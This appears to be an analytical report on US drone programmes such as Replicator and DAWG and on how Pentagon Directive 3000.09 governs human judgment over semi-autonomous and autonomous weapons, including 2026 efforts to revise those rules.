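The $53.6 billion also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion was in the regular budget. Officials said reconciliation would give them more freedom over when to spend the money, but relying on it was risky because the bill might never pass.

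By late November the bet on reconciliation appeared to have failed. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence spending bill, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*. The House bill offered DAWG $1 billion, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary. The Senate's version, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, added $3 billion in regular funding and spread the drone money across the services. Even if DAWG received both amounts, it would have about 7% of the request. That would still be several times Replicator's annual budget, and it would be regular funding, which Replicator lacked. Congress had not settled the final figure when Coons spoke.

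Jules Hurst, the official acting as Pentagon comptroller, called DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' drones and the software for coordinating them, and gives the makers live feedback. This is close to the rapid prototyping that Clark had asked for. A general at the same briefing said research money can buy some equipment but typically not a large lot of one thing, so DAWG seems less suited than Replicator to fielding thousands of a chosen product. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that officials have said little about DAWG's progress. Its director, Major General Stephen Marks, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in March. A senator opened that hearing by calling both the Pentagon and the American drone industry "years behind the curve".

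The large orders now come from a different programme, Drone Dominance. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, Oliverio reported. Replicator had planned to buy thousands of machines for the same sum over the same period. The comparison is a little unfair, because a drone at that price cannot replace one that can cross long stretches of the Pacific, but it shows how much the Pentagon's idea of a cheap drone has changed since 2023. The Army's figures are still targets, and most deliveries are due in 2027.

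In July 2026 the Pentagon put DAWG, DIU and Task Force 401 under a single manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would combine buying drones with using them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives a target date of 1 October 2027, more than two years after Replicator's deadline. Congress still has to pass the legislation for the command.

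## Human control of autonomous weapons in the coverage

A Replicator drone could steer itself while a person chose its targets. The Pentagon's rules on that choice are in Directive 3000.09, which Hicks signed in January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator. SIGNAL's report from Honolulu touched on the subject in one quotation from Ruttenberg: "Semiautonomous is the target for us." The directive defines "semiautonomous" exactly, and whether a weapon fits that definition affects how quickly the military can field it, but Ruttenberg may have been using the word more loosely.

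### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator can choose a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. "Any tank of this model" does not count as a specific group, because it describes a type of target and leaves the software to pick the tank.

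These definitions cover only weapons, so the directive does not apply to an unarmed scout drone, no matter how autonomously it flies. Replicator's label, "all-domain attritable autonomous", did not distinguish between armed and unarmed systems, but Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

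Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department has never clearly defined "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version of its directive and missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity. The standard does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander might exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The weapon must then finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input.

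US policy on autonomous weapons sets conditions for building them. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for updating the policy, said the update "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A growing number of governments and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

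One condition is testing, however the department buys the weapon. This also applies to prototypes once troops use them in operations, so the department could not have exempted Replicator by calling its purchases experiments. Testers must test the weapon against an adversary who takes countermeasures, and look for unplanned behaviour. After later software changes, they must test it again to show that the changes have not weakened safety features.

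That is hard to combine with the two-week software sprints that Okano described at WEST. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing an AI system can take longer than its maker needs to produce the next version. Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that reviewers could work alongside the developers instead of starting when the product was finished.

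An autonomous weapon usually also needs approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

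The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against equipment only;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

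The second exemption would probably have covered many systems in Replicator 2, which was meant to protect bases from small drones, but it would not have covered an attack drone that chose its own targets.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. For Replicator's first seventeen months, the deputy secretary was Hicks and the vice chairman was Grady, who together chaired the group that picked Replicator's systems. Their familiarity with the systems might have made reviews quicker. But Hicks had also set Replicator's deadline and could waive the review for a weapon, which is an uncomfortable arrangement even if she never used the power.

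### The definitions applied to a loitering munition

Suppose a loitering munition, like the Switchblade bought through Replicator, circles over a coast and sends video to a soldier. The soldier sees a missile launcher and marks it on the screen, and the munition dives. The munition is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if software first pointed out the launcher, then tracked it and guided the dive. If the munition can operate only this way, it does not need senior review.

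The soldier could instead send up the same munition with instructions to attack any launcher of that model within ten kilometres during the next half hour. The software would then find a launcher and steer the munition into it. The soldier has chosen the place, time and type of target, but not the specific launcher, so the munition is autonomous and the senior officials have to approve it. Adding an abort button would not change this, since the exemptions for supervised weapons are for defence.

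Small changes to the example can move the munition from one category to the other. The table treats the munition as having only the mode described.

| What happens | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier marks a launcher, the radio link fails, and the munition hits that launcher | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The radio link fails, and the munition finds a different launcher to hit | Autonomous | Yes |
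| The soldier marks a convoy of five launchers, and software picks one of the five | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Software proposes a launcher, and the soldier approves it after two seconds | Semi-autonomous | No |

The last row is the most troubling, because a soldier who approves whatever appears on the screen has only formally selected the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, would treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. The directive partly addresses the problem through its rules on testing, training and the design of controls, which also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

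A software update could also turn the first munition into the second without changing its appearance. The directive requires senior review for such a conversion. Replicator bought some of its autonomy software separately from its drones, so outsiders could not have learned which drones could select targets from even a complete list of the aircraft it chose.

### What Ruttenberg might have meant

If Ruttenberg was using "semiautonomous" as the directive does, the Pacific Fleet wanted people to choose the targets. That would also have helped with Replicator's timetable, because semiautonomous weapons do not need the senior review. But Ruttenberg may only have meant drones that navigate themselves while a person monitors them, in which case the term would not show who decides to fire.

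AFCEA's article supports either reading. Ruttenberg had just said he liked to imagine unmanned systems as lethal, which suggests he was thinking about weapons. SIGNAL then paraphrased him as saying that such systems could be more efficient than crewed ones and might reduce risks in the war zone, but this applies equally to unarmed vehicles. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the directive's definitions had entered mainstream debate by 2026, but an admiral speaking at a conference in 2023 may not have had them in mind. It is also unclear whether semi-autonomy was the most the fleet would accept or just the next stage.

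SIGNAL did not define "semiautonomous" or mention the directive, although it added explanations in square brackets for "INDOPACOM", "UAVs" and even "AI". Earlier in the same article, it had reported that Replicator would deliver "autonomous systems". A reader could have concluded that the fleet wanted something more cautious than Replicator was offering, or that the two words meant much the same.

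The distinction mattered commercially as well as ethically. A company may have to wait for two rounds of senior approval if its drone selects its own targets, but not if the drone waits for an operator. Many people in Ruttenberg's audience would have wanted to know which kind of drone the fleet intended to buy.

The other four SIGNAL drone articles do not connect human control to Replicator. Paparo's advice at WEST to send machines instead of people was about keeping sailors out of danger, not about their control over the weapons. Five articles about drones are too few to judge how SIGNAL covers AI ethics or weapons policy in general.

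### Supervising thousands of drones

DIU was consulting Pentagon policy officials about the directive by February 2024, while Replicator was still choosing systems. It is mildly reassuring that DIU, though in a hurry, was at least talking to the officials responsible for the rules. The public did not learn what they decided about any particular weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson had said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, but by October 2023 the department was keeping quiet about the subject, DefenseScoop reported.

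DIU was buying software meant to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones. Critics doubted that one person could supervise so many. Experts told Bajak in November 2023 that faster computing and direct communication between machines would push people into supervisory roles, particularly if militaries used lethal drones in swarms.

Ruttenberg wanted drones that were both semi-autonomous and very numerous. On the strict reading of his remark, these goals conflict unless the fleet also has many operators. Suppose 1,000 loitering munitions each find one possible target, and an operator needs 30 seconds to watch the video and decide. The decisions take 500 minutes in total. If all the targets appear within ten minutes, the force needs 50 operators doing nothing else. With only five, it has to leave most of the drones waiting, cut each decision to three seconds, or let the software choose.

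The conflict is weaker when targets are grouped together. An operator could select a particular flotilla in one decision and let the software divide its ships among 100 drones, and the drones would all still be semi-autonomous under the directive. This would be much harder with launchers scattered among civilian lorries, because the operator would have to examine each one separately.

The Pentagon replied to such worries that its existing policy applied to every system. That is true of armed systems, but the directive sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. It does require that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. A control screen might easily meet that requirement with one drone but overwhelm an operator supervising 200. Senior reviewers could therefore reject an autonomous swarm for leaving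 too little room for human judgment. They would not review a swarm that the department had classed as semi-autonomous, although testers should still examine it.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

The January 2023 version was still the Pentagon's policy on 5 June 2026, when President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It does not repeat the phrase about human judgment, but it does call for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A fully autonomous weapon could meet that standard with a human supervisor who never selects a target. But the definition covers AI in all national security work, so the Pentagon could keep a stricter one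 for weapons.

The deadline was 3 September. Almost three weeks later, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review as a current requirement and cited the directive, so the Pentagon had probably not yet published a replacement that abolished the review.

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the rush. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict the use of their bases, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into causing an incident. The risk is especially relevant to a war in the Pacific, where the United States would depend on foreign bases. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego also asked whether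 DAWG, which had inherited Replicator's work, had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June, would put the senior review into law and make "human judgment" more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or take manual control. The military would keep records of how systems selected their targets and a central list of failures and near misses.

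The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It also assigned much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called on Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

Stronger rules would help only if the Pentagon followed them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons with target recognition, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical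 principles and its responsible AI strategy, so these lapses weaken the Pentagon's assurance that existing policy covers every system.
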